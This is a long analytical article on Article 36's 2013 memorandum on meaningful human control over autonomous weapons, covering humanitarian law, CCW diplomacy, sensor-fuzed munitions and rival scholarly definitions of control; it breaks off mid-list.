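# Article 36's 2013 memorandum on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

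## Where the phrase came from

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The phrase refers to the control that Article 36 believes people must exercise over every individual attack. Article 36 first used it in April 2013, in a paper on British defence policy. In November 2013 it gave diplomats in Geneva a three-page memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, and asked them to work out what makes human control over an attack meaningful.

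### The convention and the law on attacks

The diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states agreed in 1980 as a framework for rules on weapons of particular humanitarian concern. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war, among other things. The parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single government can stop a negotiation, and those who want one need wording that reluctant governments will tolerate. In November 2013 the parties were due to make a modest decision, on whether to adopt a mandate for talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". France, which chaired the annual meeting, had proposed the mandate, as Article 36 told journalists a week earlier in *Governments to decide whether to start talks on killer robots* (2013).

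International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already limits attacks with any weapon. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 reviewed them in a 2016 background paper. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must direct an attack at a specific military objective and never at civilians. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time, so a building that is a lawful target one day may be protected the next. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm attackers expect must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objective, choose means and methods with care, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves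 unlawful.

Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the organisation took its name, imposes another duty long before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Christof Heyns (2013) pointed out to the UN Human Rights Council, in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, that states carry out these reviews themselves, in good faith, and that nobody can oblige them to disclose the results. Britain conducts such reviews and keeps them private.

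### In the loop and on the loop

Before 2013, people who argued about human control over weapons mostly spoke of a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. In its report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in this loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command, as armed drones did at the time. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select targets and fire while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input.

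The middle category was a problem from the start. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, has a human operator. But the writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quoted, observed that this operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators want to overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter. Heyns took the same view, because machines often decide in nanoseconds and use information that the supervisor may not be able to access. He also described a "wider loop" of people who program a weapon's goals and decide to activate it. By that definition, every weapon that anyone expects to build has a human in the loop. These terms describe where a person is in the process, but not what that person knows or can still change.

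### The campaign for a ban

Organised opposition began among academics in September 2009, when Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They called for a discussion of arms control, including a possible ban on armed autonomous systems. On 5 March 2012, Bolton, Nash and Moyes called outright for a ban in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, written for Article 36. They drew on the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, arguing that a weapon set off by its victim's approach can rarely tell soldiers from civilians. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the organisation as the first NGO to call for an international ban. The claim is fair if one regards the 2009 committee as a group of scholars asking for a discussion.

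In October 2012 a group of NGOs, many of whose staff had worked together against landmines and cluster munitions, met in New York and agreed to build a joint campaign. *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, came out on 19 November, two days before the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons. The two organizations concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law. They argued that a robot would lack the grasp of human intentions needed to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. It would also have no compassion to restrain it, and a court could not fairly punish anyone if it killed unlawfully. They recommended a treaty banning the development, production and use of such weapons.

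Much of that case rests on predictions about what machines will never be able to do. Article 36 praised *Losing Humanity* as the first detailed case from a civil society organisation, but advised campaigners against tying their opposition too closely to claims about what robots could or could not do in future. It added that quite simple systems might be just as troubling and more imminent. A demand about the human role avoids this problem because better sensors would not meet it.

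Heyns, whose report is dated 9 April 2013, was more cautious than Human Rights Watch about the technology. He doubted that a robot could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, and noted that lawyers explain proportionality using notions such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". Yet he also thought that a robot, having no life to protect, could hold its fire until someone shot at it. In his view, a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He also raised the question of whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill, which no improvement in performance could settle. He asked for national moratoria on testing, producing and using these weapons, among other activities, until states had agreed on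 an international framework, and for a panel of experts to report within a year. Britain declined to adopt a moratorium, according to UNA-UK, the British United Nations association. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in Heyns's report.

Article 36 hosted the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 22 and 23 April 2013, and Human Rights Watch was the campaign's first coordinator. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) still used the older vocabulary there, telling the press that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on the battlefield. Article 36 used the launch to publicise a different phrase, "meaningful human control".

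### The paper on British policy

The phrase appears in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper subtitled "UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons". Its cover is dated April 2013. Laura Boillot's web posting of the paper is dated Friday 19 April, but Article 36's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), issued the following Tuesday, describes the paper as published "today". The staff probably put the text online first and held the announcement for the launch. The text was finished no earlier than 26 March, because it quotes a ministerial statement from that day.

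That statement came from Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, who promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Systems*. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports its finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorised an attack, it would be legally no different from one by a manned aircraft, according to the note. It would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without consulting a human. The note concluded that this "would be entirely legal" if the ministry could show that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and the rules of engagement.

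The ministry thought the step would be difficult. It expected testing and certification to be extremely expensive, and it thought the judgements needed for distinction and proportionality would probably require artificial intelligence, which it expected in less than 15 years. But it considered a degree of autonomous operation "probably achievable now" for easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings.

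Article 36 called this a naïve conception of the law. No formula determines when civilian harm is excessive, so commanders have to make a moral judgement, and states and scholars disagree about how to make it. On this account, the rules have force because people who are free to break them choose to comply, and hardly anyone would want to field a machine that was free to break them. This is a strong argument against the idea of a machine that applies the law, but it does not settle whether a commander may lawfully launch a machine whose behaviour he can foresee.

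Armed forces already face that second question with weapons that work this way, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns and sensor-fuzed weapons. Sensor-fuzed weapons are munitions that search a chosen area with sensors and strike an object matching their programmed target description. Defenders of these weapons argue that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long they run. Article 36 found no guidance in the doctrine note on how narrowly to set the target description or the area and time of operation. The organisation feared that without such guidance, human control would gradually diminish.

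Strictly speaking, the minister's promise was compatible with the doctrine note, because a government can consider a weapon lawful and still promise never to use it. Any conflict depends on what Astor meant by control, which the government did little to explain. On 17 June 2013 the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated the promise in the House of Commons, in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces. He added that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 had rejected that standard two months earlier. A promise of control in this sense would rule out nothing, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters.

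Burt had also written in March that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 replied that Britain had reason to support a treaty either way. If existing law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, the government should say so and back an instrument that made this explicit. If existing law allowed them, only a new rule could secure what the government had promised. The second argument will persuade only a government that wants to bind other states, or its own successors, to its present policy.

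The paper's positive proposal is a list of three requirements for meaningful human control, which Article 36 left open to additions:

- **Information.** The operator and others responsible for planning need adequate information about the target area, the reason why a specific object has come up as a target, the objectives of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
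- **Action.** A human operator must initiate the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

Whether an operator is "in the loop" or "on the loop" does not determine whether these requirements are met. An operator on the loop who refrains from using a veto performs no positive action, and an operator in the loop who presses a button without knowing why the target was chosen lacks the required information. The paper does not settle how much information is "adequate".

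Article 36 insisted that meaningful human control must apply to individual attacks. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control ceases to be meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require specific and timely consideration of the target, the context and the anticipated effects. This focus on individual attacks matches humanitarian law, which requires commanders to judge each attack in its own circumstances. Heather Roff, a scholar who later worked on the concept with Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes also saw this focus as a way to confine autonomous systems in time and space. It helped him show how hard it is to program a list of permissible targets in advance when permissibility depends on context. The April paper contains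 no test for where one attack ends and the next begins, so a state could describe a week-long patrol as a single attack and claim that one launch order satisfies the requirement of positive action.

### Who coined the phrase

The phrase did not originate in the November memorandum, because the April paper already contains the full wording, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the term and cites the April paper. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* traces the term to the same paper. Article 36 said in 2016 that it had coined the term, and Roff's essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law names Moyes as the person who did so. Some of these sources had ties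 to Moyes: he took part in a meeting on the concept that UNIDIR convened in May 2014, and Roff began working with him that year. The April paper's date and wording nevertheless support their account. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022) also credits Article 36, but says the term was first outlined in a 2014 paper, although the April paper had used it in 2013.

The expression "human control" predates "meaningful human control". UNIDIR cites a 2010 statement by experts in Berlin who warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force, and the US Department of Defense wrote in a planning document for 2011 that decisions to use force would stay "under human control" for the foreseeable future. Asaro (2012) came closest in substance, arguing in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* for a duty never to let a machine initiate lethal force without a human determination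 that doing so is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro co-founded the robot arms control committee to which Article 36's staff also belonged, and the memorandum cites his article, so the two formulations may well have come from the same conversations. Article 36 added the word "meaningful", which makes the quality of control the issue, and tied control to the individual attack in a phrase short enough for diplomats to repeat.

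The April paper had challenged one government over its own doctrine. On 14 November 2013, the first day of the CCW meeting, Article 36 (2013) urged all the states there to focus on how they would define meaningful human control over individual attacks, and referred them to the memorandum it had circulated. Human Rights Watch used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its statement the same day.

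## What the memorandum argues

When Article 36 wrote the memorandum, it believed that no state had yet deployed a fully autonomous weapon, but that China, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States might be working towards one. It wanted governments to agree on what they would accept, and to ban the rest, before such weapons arrived. It was concerned about injury and damage to property and the natural environment as well as killing. It also thought an autonomous weapon could consist of several machines. For example, a computer almost anywhere in the world could use information from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by another weapon, without any human action.

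### Two extremes and the question between them

Article 36 started with a weapon that could "roam at will" and kill people without reporting back to an operator, and said no state was likely to defend it. It then described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire unless they press the button, but a simple switch could do the same job. This arrangement would also fail the April paper's requirement of adequate information.

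Governments that accept both judgements agree that people must have some control, and that a person's mere involvement does not provide it. They may still disagree about how much control is enough. Article 36 made this its key question: "In the operation of AWS, what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems.) It broke the question into four:

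- What is the nature of the control that people should exercise over an autonomous weapon?
- At what point does that control stop being meaningful?
- To what extent can computer programming serve as a form of "human" control?
- When can states no longer be confident of applying the rules on force, the protection of people and accountability?

Whether programming a weapon counts as human control is an especially difficult question. If it does, even the roaming weapon is under human control, but if it never does, some weapons already in service select targets without human control. Article 36 did not answer the question and went on to discuss one of those weapons.

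### How a sensor-fuzed weapon finds its target

Article 36 uses the sensor-fuzed weapon as its example and names two models, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, both 155 mm artillery shells. Long before any attack, engineers give the weapon its sensors and a description of the targets it should strike. The commander chooses where the weapon will search and when to fire. The shell releases two submunitions above that area, and each seeks its own target, as BAE Systems explains in *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*.

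According to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), each SMArt 155 submunition then descends by parachute while its infrared and radar sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral. When the readings match the stored description, an explosive charge turns a metal dish into a slug and drives it into the top of the target, where armour is usually thinnest. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself.

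Sensor-fuzed munitions search a small area for a short time. *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008), a manufacturer's presentation, gives SMArt 155 a search area of about 35,000 square metres and a starting height of 150 metres. *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002) gives BONUS a search area of about 32,000 square metres, roughly a circle 200 metres across. BONUS starts searching at 175 metres and falls at 45 metres per second, so it has about four seconds to find a target, and the warhead fires as soon as the sensors detect one.

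The memorandum's statement that the weapon "homes in" on its target is wrong, because the submunition fires its slug from above. Article 36 (2014) corrected this in an updated version the following May. The error does not affect the argument. Once the gun has fired, the commander can no longer control what the weapon hits within the area, and it strikes the first object that matches the target description. People exercise control beforehand, through the target description, the sensors, the search area and the search time.

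Some definitions of autonomous weapons include weapons that already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, lists mines and sensor-fuzed munitions as examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Article 36's belief that nobody had deployed fully autonomous weapons therefore depends on the meaning of "fully", which Article 36 did not define.

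### Proxy indicators and context

A sensor detects heat, shape or some other physical feature, which Article 36 called a "proxy indicator" of a valid target. It cannot detect whether something is a military objective. A weapon that searches for engine heat to find armoured vehicles might therefore strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus in the combat zone.

That worry is fair for a weapon that relies on heat alone, but less so for newer models. According to Jenzen-Jones, the Mark II version of BONUS also measures an object's shape with a laser and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. He adds that older sensor-fuzed weapons still in service have only a limited ability to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. In a test that Gerhardsson reported, 25 BONUS submunitions produced 19 target detections, three false alarms and three self-destructions. He did not say what caused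 the false alarms, so the test is of little use in judging the risk to civilian traffic. In its 2014 update, Article 36 complained that neither the manufacturers nor the states fielding these weapons had published which civilian objects might match.

Richard Moyes developed the point in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), where he distinguished what a weapon's users intend to hit from what matches its target description. A narrow description may miss real targets, while a crude one matches more civilian objects. He argued that testers should not try a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles.

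Better recognition would solve only part of the problem, because an object's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. For example, the ICRC says that a civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition to reach the front is a military objective only while they use it. A tank's status is much more stable. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

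Article 36 asked whether a state may deploy a weapon without knowing which unintended objects it could attack, or knowing that it will misidentify a certain percentage of objects. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user does not know what, apart from enemy military vehicles, could trigger a strike, or could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger one. Article 36 also asked whether it is consistent with human dignity to base decisions to kill on broad parameters that a machine applies mechanically. The memorandum does not develop this objection, which would apply even to a weapon with a low error rate.

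### Limits on area and time

Armed forces already control such weapons by limiting where and how long they operate. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should know which civilian objects are at risk, and can then apply the law and call off the attack if necessary.

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of both limits. Suppose some civilian vehicles, the "look-alikes", match the target description. The expected number of look-alikes a weapon encounters is their density times the area searched, plus their arrival rate times the duration of the search. The figures below are invented.

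| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.03 km² | 10 km² |
| Duration | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| Look-alikes per km² | 2 | 2 |
| Arrivals per hour | 6 | 40 |
| Expected at the start | 0.06 | 20 |
| Expected arrivals during the search | 0.02 | 120 |
| **Expected total** | **0.08** | **140** |

The small search will usually encounter no look-alikes. In the large one, even a perfect survey beforehand would find the 20 vehicles already there but not the 120 that arrive later. Limiting the area makes the ground easier to check, and limiting the time keeps the check from going out of date.

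These totals count opportunities for error, and the number of errors also depends on the weapon. Suppose the large area contains five tanks as well as the 20 look-alikes, and a single-shot weapon is equally likely to find any of the 25 first. It has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A weapon that can strike repeatedly for three hours could hit many of the civilian vehicles.

### Testing the premises

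The memorandum does not number its premises, but its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack in its context.
2. They cannot do this unless they can foresee what the weapon may strike.
3. A weapon that relies on proxy indicators may strike things its users do not intend to hit.
4. Commanders can foresee those strikes only if the target description is tight, the area small and the time short.

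It follows that a weapon operating outside such limits is not under meaningful human control.

Few participants in the debate deny that people must make the legal judgement, but there is disagreement about when they must make it. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. If he is right, advance knowledge of a small area is not enough. Either a person must keep watching or the weapon's sensors must do part of the verification, and the second option again raises the question of whether programming counts as human control. However, the law requires only what is feasible, and a commander can do very little during a four-second search. The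 memorandum is unclear on this point. It refers to a commander who can "suspend or cancel" an attack, but in its own example the commander loses that option when the gun fires.

A small search area does not guarantee that a commander knows what is in it, either. In the invented small search, an average of 0.06 vehicles are present and six arrive each hour, so each stays for about 36 seconds. An artillery shell can be in the air for longer than that, so a road that was clear when the gun fired may have a bus on it when the search begins. Density matters as much as size. In a town with 200 look-alikes per square kilometre, the same small search would start with six of them, whereas a search of 100 square kilometres of desert with one per 1,000 square kilometres would start with 0.1. The memorandum sets a standard for what a commander "should be expected" to know, but someone still has to check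 what in the area matches.

Article 36's use of the sensor-fuzed weapon as an example also does not imply approval of it. Article 36 said that the handling of existing weapons provides "critical guidance", but its question about the school bus concerns those same weapons. Long use does not make a weapon acceptable. States tried restricting mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, in 1980 and 1996 before most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

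Sensor-fuzed shells have been treated more leniently. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to engage a single object, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. SMArt 155 meets these criteria, according to Jenzen-Jones. The criteria do not cover how well the sensors distinguish a tank from a lorry or how large an area they search, so a state that cites the exemption has not answered Article 36's questions.

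The memorandum does not define "meaningful", so a government can declare that its present practice qualifies, and nothing in the text refutes it. Scholars later argued over whether this vagueness was useful. Like the April paper, the memorandum also leaves "attack" undefined, which may matter more. One BONUS shell can strike two vehicles, which could be counted as one attack or two. The ICRC acknowledges disagreement on this point, but counts each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. On that view, a single general approval for a long patrol would not be enough. In its 2014 update, Article 36 accepted that what counts as an individual attack needed discussion.

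### Existing weapons and the call for a ban

Article 36's most practical demand in the memorandum is that states explain in detail how they ensure control over weapons they already own or are developing. It listed missile defences, sensor-fuzed weapons, remote-controlled weapons and sentry robots. If a government cannot explain what its present sensors might mistake for a target, it has little basis for assurances about more complicated weapons, or for the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires. One can accept this argument without supporting a ban. Armed forces have a reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knows the target description can design better decoys. But Article 36 later conceded that even commanders need to know only what will trigger the weapon in practice, not the exact sensor values. Governments could disclose some of this practical information at less risk.

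Article 36 also warned that claims of better sensors and programming would lead states to let weapons operate over "ever wider areas for longer periods of time". It wanted states to keep tight limits on area and time, whatever producers and users considered feasible. One objection is that better sensors would rule out more look-alikes. If a new sensor rejected 999 of every 1,000 look-alikes in the large search, the expected number remaining would fall from 140 to 0.14, not far above the number for the small search. Someone who cares only about errors might then accept the larger area.

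Article 36 could reply that the figure comes from the manufacturer, and that the commander still would not know what the weapon will hit, or where and when. A later paper (Article 36, 2019) calls this a "window of uncertainty". But if the sensor really is that accurate, the uncertainty matters only if human control has value beyond preventing errors, and the memorandum offers little argument that it does.

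The ICRC reported in 2026 that armed forces still typically used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and under human supervision. It also saw them loosening limits on where they used these weapons and against what, which is the kind of change Article 36 had warned about. The ICRC did not measure whether search areas or times had grown.

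Article 36 called for a ban but, awkwardly, left states to work out where meaningful human control ends. It declared that deploying autonomous weapons outside such control was "neither ethically nor legally acceptable", but a government could endorse that principle and expect the eventual limit to allow everything it planned to build. Leaving the definition open was also an advantage in a forum that works by consensus, because governments that would have rejected a finished definition could still discuss the question. The claim that such deployment was legally unacceptable needed more support. In its statement to the meeting, Article 36 said that new international rules "will be necessary" to ensure meaningful human control, which suggests that it did not think existing law was enough.

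### The American survey

Article 36 ended the memorandum by appealing to a public sense that giving machines the power to kill "crosses a moral line". As evidence, it cited a survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Carpenter recalled in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that she wanted to test whether the public really was opposed to such weapons.

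The polling company YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans from 10 to 12 May 2013. Carpenter (2013) reports in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* that 39 per cent strongly opposed the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war and 16 per cent somewhat opposed it. Another 16 per cent somewhat favoured it, 10 per cent strongly favoured it and 18 per cent were unsure. Fifty-three per cent supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to kill. The poll's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points.

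The memorandum's endnote presents the 10, 16 and 18 per cent as shares of those who did not oppose the weapons, but they are shares of all respondents. Among those who were not opposed, about 23 per cent were strongly in favour. The mistake comes from Carpenter's own 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*. She also reported there that, in the roughly half of the written answers she had coded by then, supporters most often mentioned protecting troops.

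The survey covered only one country. It asked about weapons that fire "without a human in the loop", so it does not show how much control is enough. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a later survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons were more error-prone than human-operated ones. Purely moral opposition would not depend on the error rate, so some of the opposition is probably practical. In December 2020, an Ipsos poll across 28 countries found 62 per cent opposed to autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll.

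## How Article 36 and scholars tried to define it

### The May 2014 update

Six months after the memorandum, diplomats returned to Geneva for the CCW's first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Article 36 gave them an updated version, *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, which called for states to make meaningful human control over individual attacks an explicit legal requirement and to prohibit weapons that operate without it. It said that "sufficient" or "appropriate" control would express much the same idea. Article 36 also noted that Christof Heyns had used a similar phrase in a speech that April, when he called for humans to retain "meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack".

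The hardest question in the 2013 memorandum was how far programming could serve as human control. Article 36 later changed the wording slightly, asking how far programming could "augment or enable" such control. This made programming an aid to human control and no longer a possible substitute for it. Article 36 also warned states against thinking of weapons as making legal judgements.

The update added the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a stored target signature. Users can set it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a set area. These limits were not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. The Royal Air Force therefore had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser, as Amoroso and Tamburrini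 recount in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021).

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some spoke of control over weapon systems, and others of control over "critical functions" such as selecting and attacking targets. The difference matters because a state can claim to control a weapon system that it has tested and can switch off, even if nobody has considered a particular attack. UNIDIR pointed out that a machine may do exactly what its designers predict and still produce a surprising result in an unfamiliar setting. It found precedents for time limits in the rules on sea mines and remotely delivered landmines, but asked whether users would just reactivate a weapon each time the limit expired.

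### Competing lists of requirements

At the May 2014 meeting, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed a strict minimum standard. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", and people would need time to deliberate about the target and the ability to abort the attack quickly.

Two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, thought this unrealistic. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with the way armed forces already fight. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre considered human control meaningful in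 these cases and looked for what they had in common. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

The list does not require that anyone be able to recall a weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre derived it from present practice, so it can hardly be used to judge whether that practice is good enough, which is what Article 36 wanted states to explain. They also left open whether control must cover each attack, and whether the phrase adds a new legal requirement or only helps armed forces comply with existing law. They asked what problem would remain if a weapon could meet every existing rule. They suggested that nobody might be accountable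 when the weapon malfunctioned, that people might lose moral responsibility for killing, and that one failure could lead it to attack many wrong targets.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises that restate the memorandum's extremes: some human control is necessary, and pressing a fire button on cue does not provide it. From there they proposed four elements:

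- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The requirements for the technology itself and for intervention were additions to Article 36's list of April 2013.

Roff and Moyes then divided human control into three layers. Before a conflict, people exercise it through design, acquisition and training, including guidance on where a weapon may be used. During the conflict, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people to account, and the prospect of this influences how designers and commanders behave.

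They were firm that, at the tactical level (the middle layer), a person must apply legal judgement to each attack and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They were looser about intervention, which could come within picoseconds or days, and from "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-off could therefore count towards human control, so their test does not fully settle the question about programming.

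Moyes used the same four elements in a background paper for Article 36, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, but gave more attention to the law. He argued that humanitarian law addresses people, and that a machine firing at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle runs a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, rather than applying the rule of distinction itself. On his account, a machine may not set its own objective, because people must judge an attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time.

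He mainly feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "an attack". A commander might approve a whole operation because its overall effects seemed acceptable, even though many actions within it would be unlawful on their own. He also used this argument to answer governments that considered national weapons reviews sufficient, arguing that reviewers would be applying rules centered on the term "attack" when the new weapons were already making its meaning less precise.

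Moyes also refined the memorandum's point about area and time by adding that the surroundings matter, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

### A munition that hunts radars

Israel's Harpy NG is a useful test of these definitions. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without further human action.

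Suppose a commander launches a munition over land where there are enemy radars and few civilians. Six hours later, the crew of a mobile radar parks beside a hospital and switches the radar on. The munition identifies the radar correctly, and the radar is still a military objective, but the expected harm to civilians has changed and the munition cannot detect that. The verdicts below are inferences from each definition.

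| Definition | Requirement that matters most | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting | Fails, even without the hospital |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful | Passes only if the commander had good reason to expect the area to stay clear of civilians |
| Roff and Moyes | Human action while the information is still relevant, with potential for intervention | Fails once the information is out of date, unless something can stop the weapon in time |
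| Article 36, *Key elements* | Human judgement about a specific objective at the time | Fails if nobody assessed this radar in its present surroundings |

The rule against moving from one attack to the next makes no difference here, because the munition destroys itself when it strikes. It would matter for a reusable drone carrying several missiles. Over an empty sea, Horowitz and Scharre's definition would probably allow the munition, while Moyes's would still raise doubts about the nine hours. A radio link for aborting the attack would help only if the person using it could see the hospital.

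### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought the debate lacked a theory of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they took one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia prevents them from going outside to help a person in danger is not responding to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own. The two philosophers treated a weapon and the people around it as one such process, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

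Their first condition, which they called *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They explained this with conditionals borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If children were at the target, the system would register them, and if there were none, it would not. The system must also change its behaviour when the people's reasons change.

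A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The example makes the memorandum's point about proxy indicators more exact, since it shows that a sensor may be right in every test and still be responding to the wrong thing.

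The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do, and that the same person understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a gap in responsibility.

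A harm can be traced to a decision made long before it, as with a drunk driver's decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore did not insist on a human decision close in time to every attack, although Asaro and others had. But they doubted that existing military procedures were enough, since a commander may be unable to make all the assessments those procedures require.

The radar-hunting munition fails the tracking condition if its commander wants to spare hospitals, because it would strike anyway, but it arguably passes if the commander does not care about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted this kind of result. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law may have meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason. The condition can also refer to the reasons of designers or legislators, in which case the munition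 might fail again. Their theory leaves the question of whose reasons count to further moral argument.

### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, doubted that one standard could suit every weapon. They began by identifying three purposes of human control. People must act as a fail-safe, because a machine that performs better on average can still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Human control must also make it possible to assign criminal responsibility. Finally, because a machine is not a moral agent, a person must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

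They then adapted five levels of control from Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders:

1. A person selects the target and initiates the attack.
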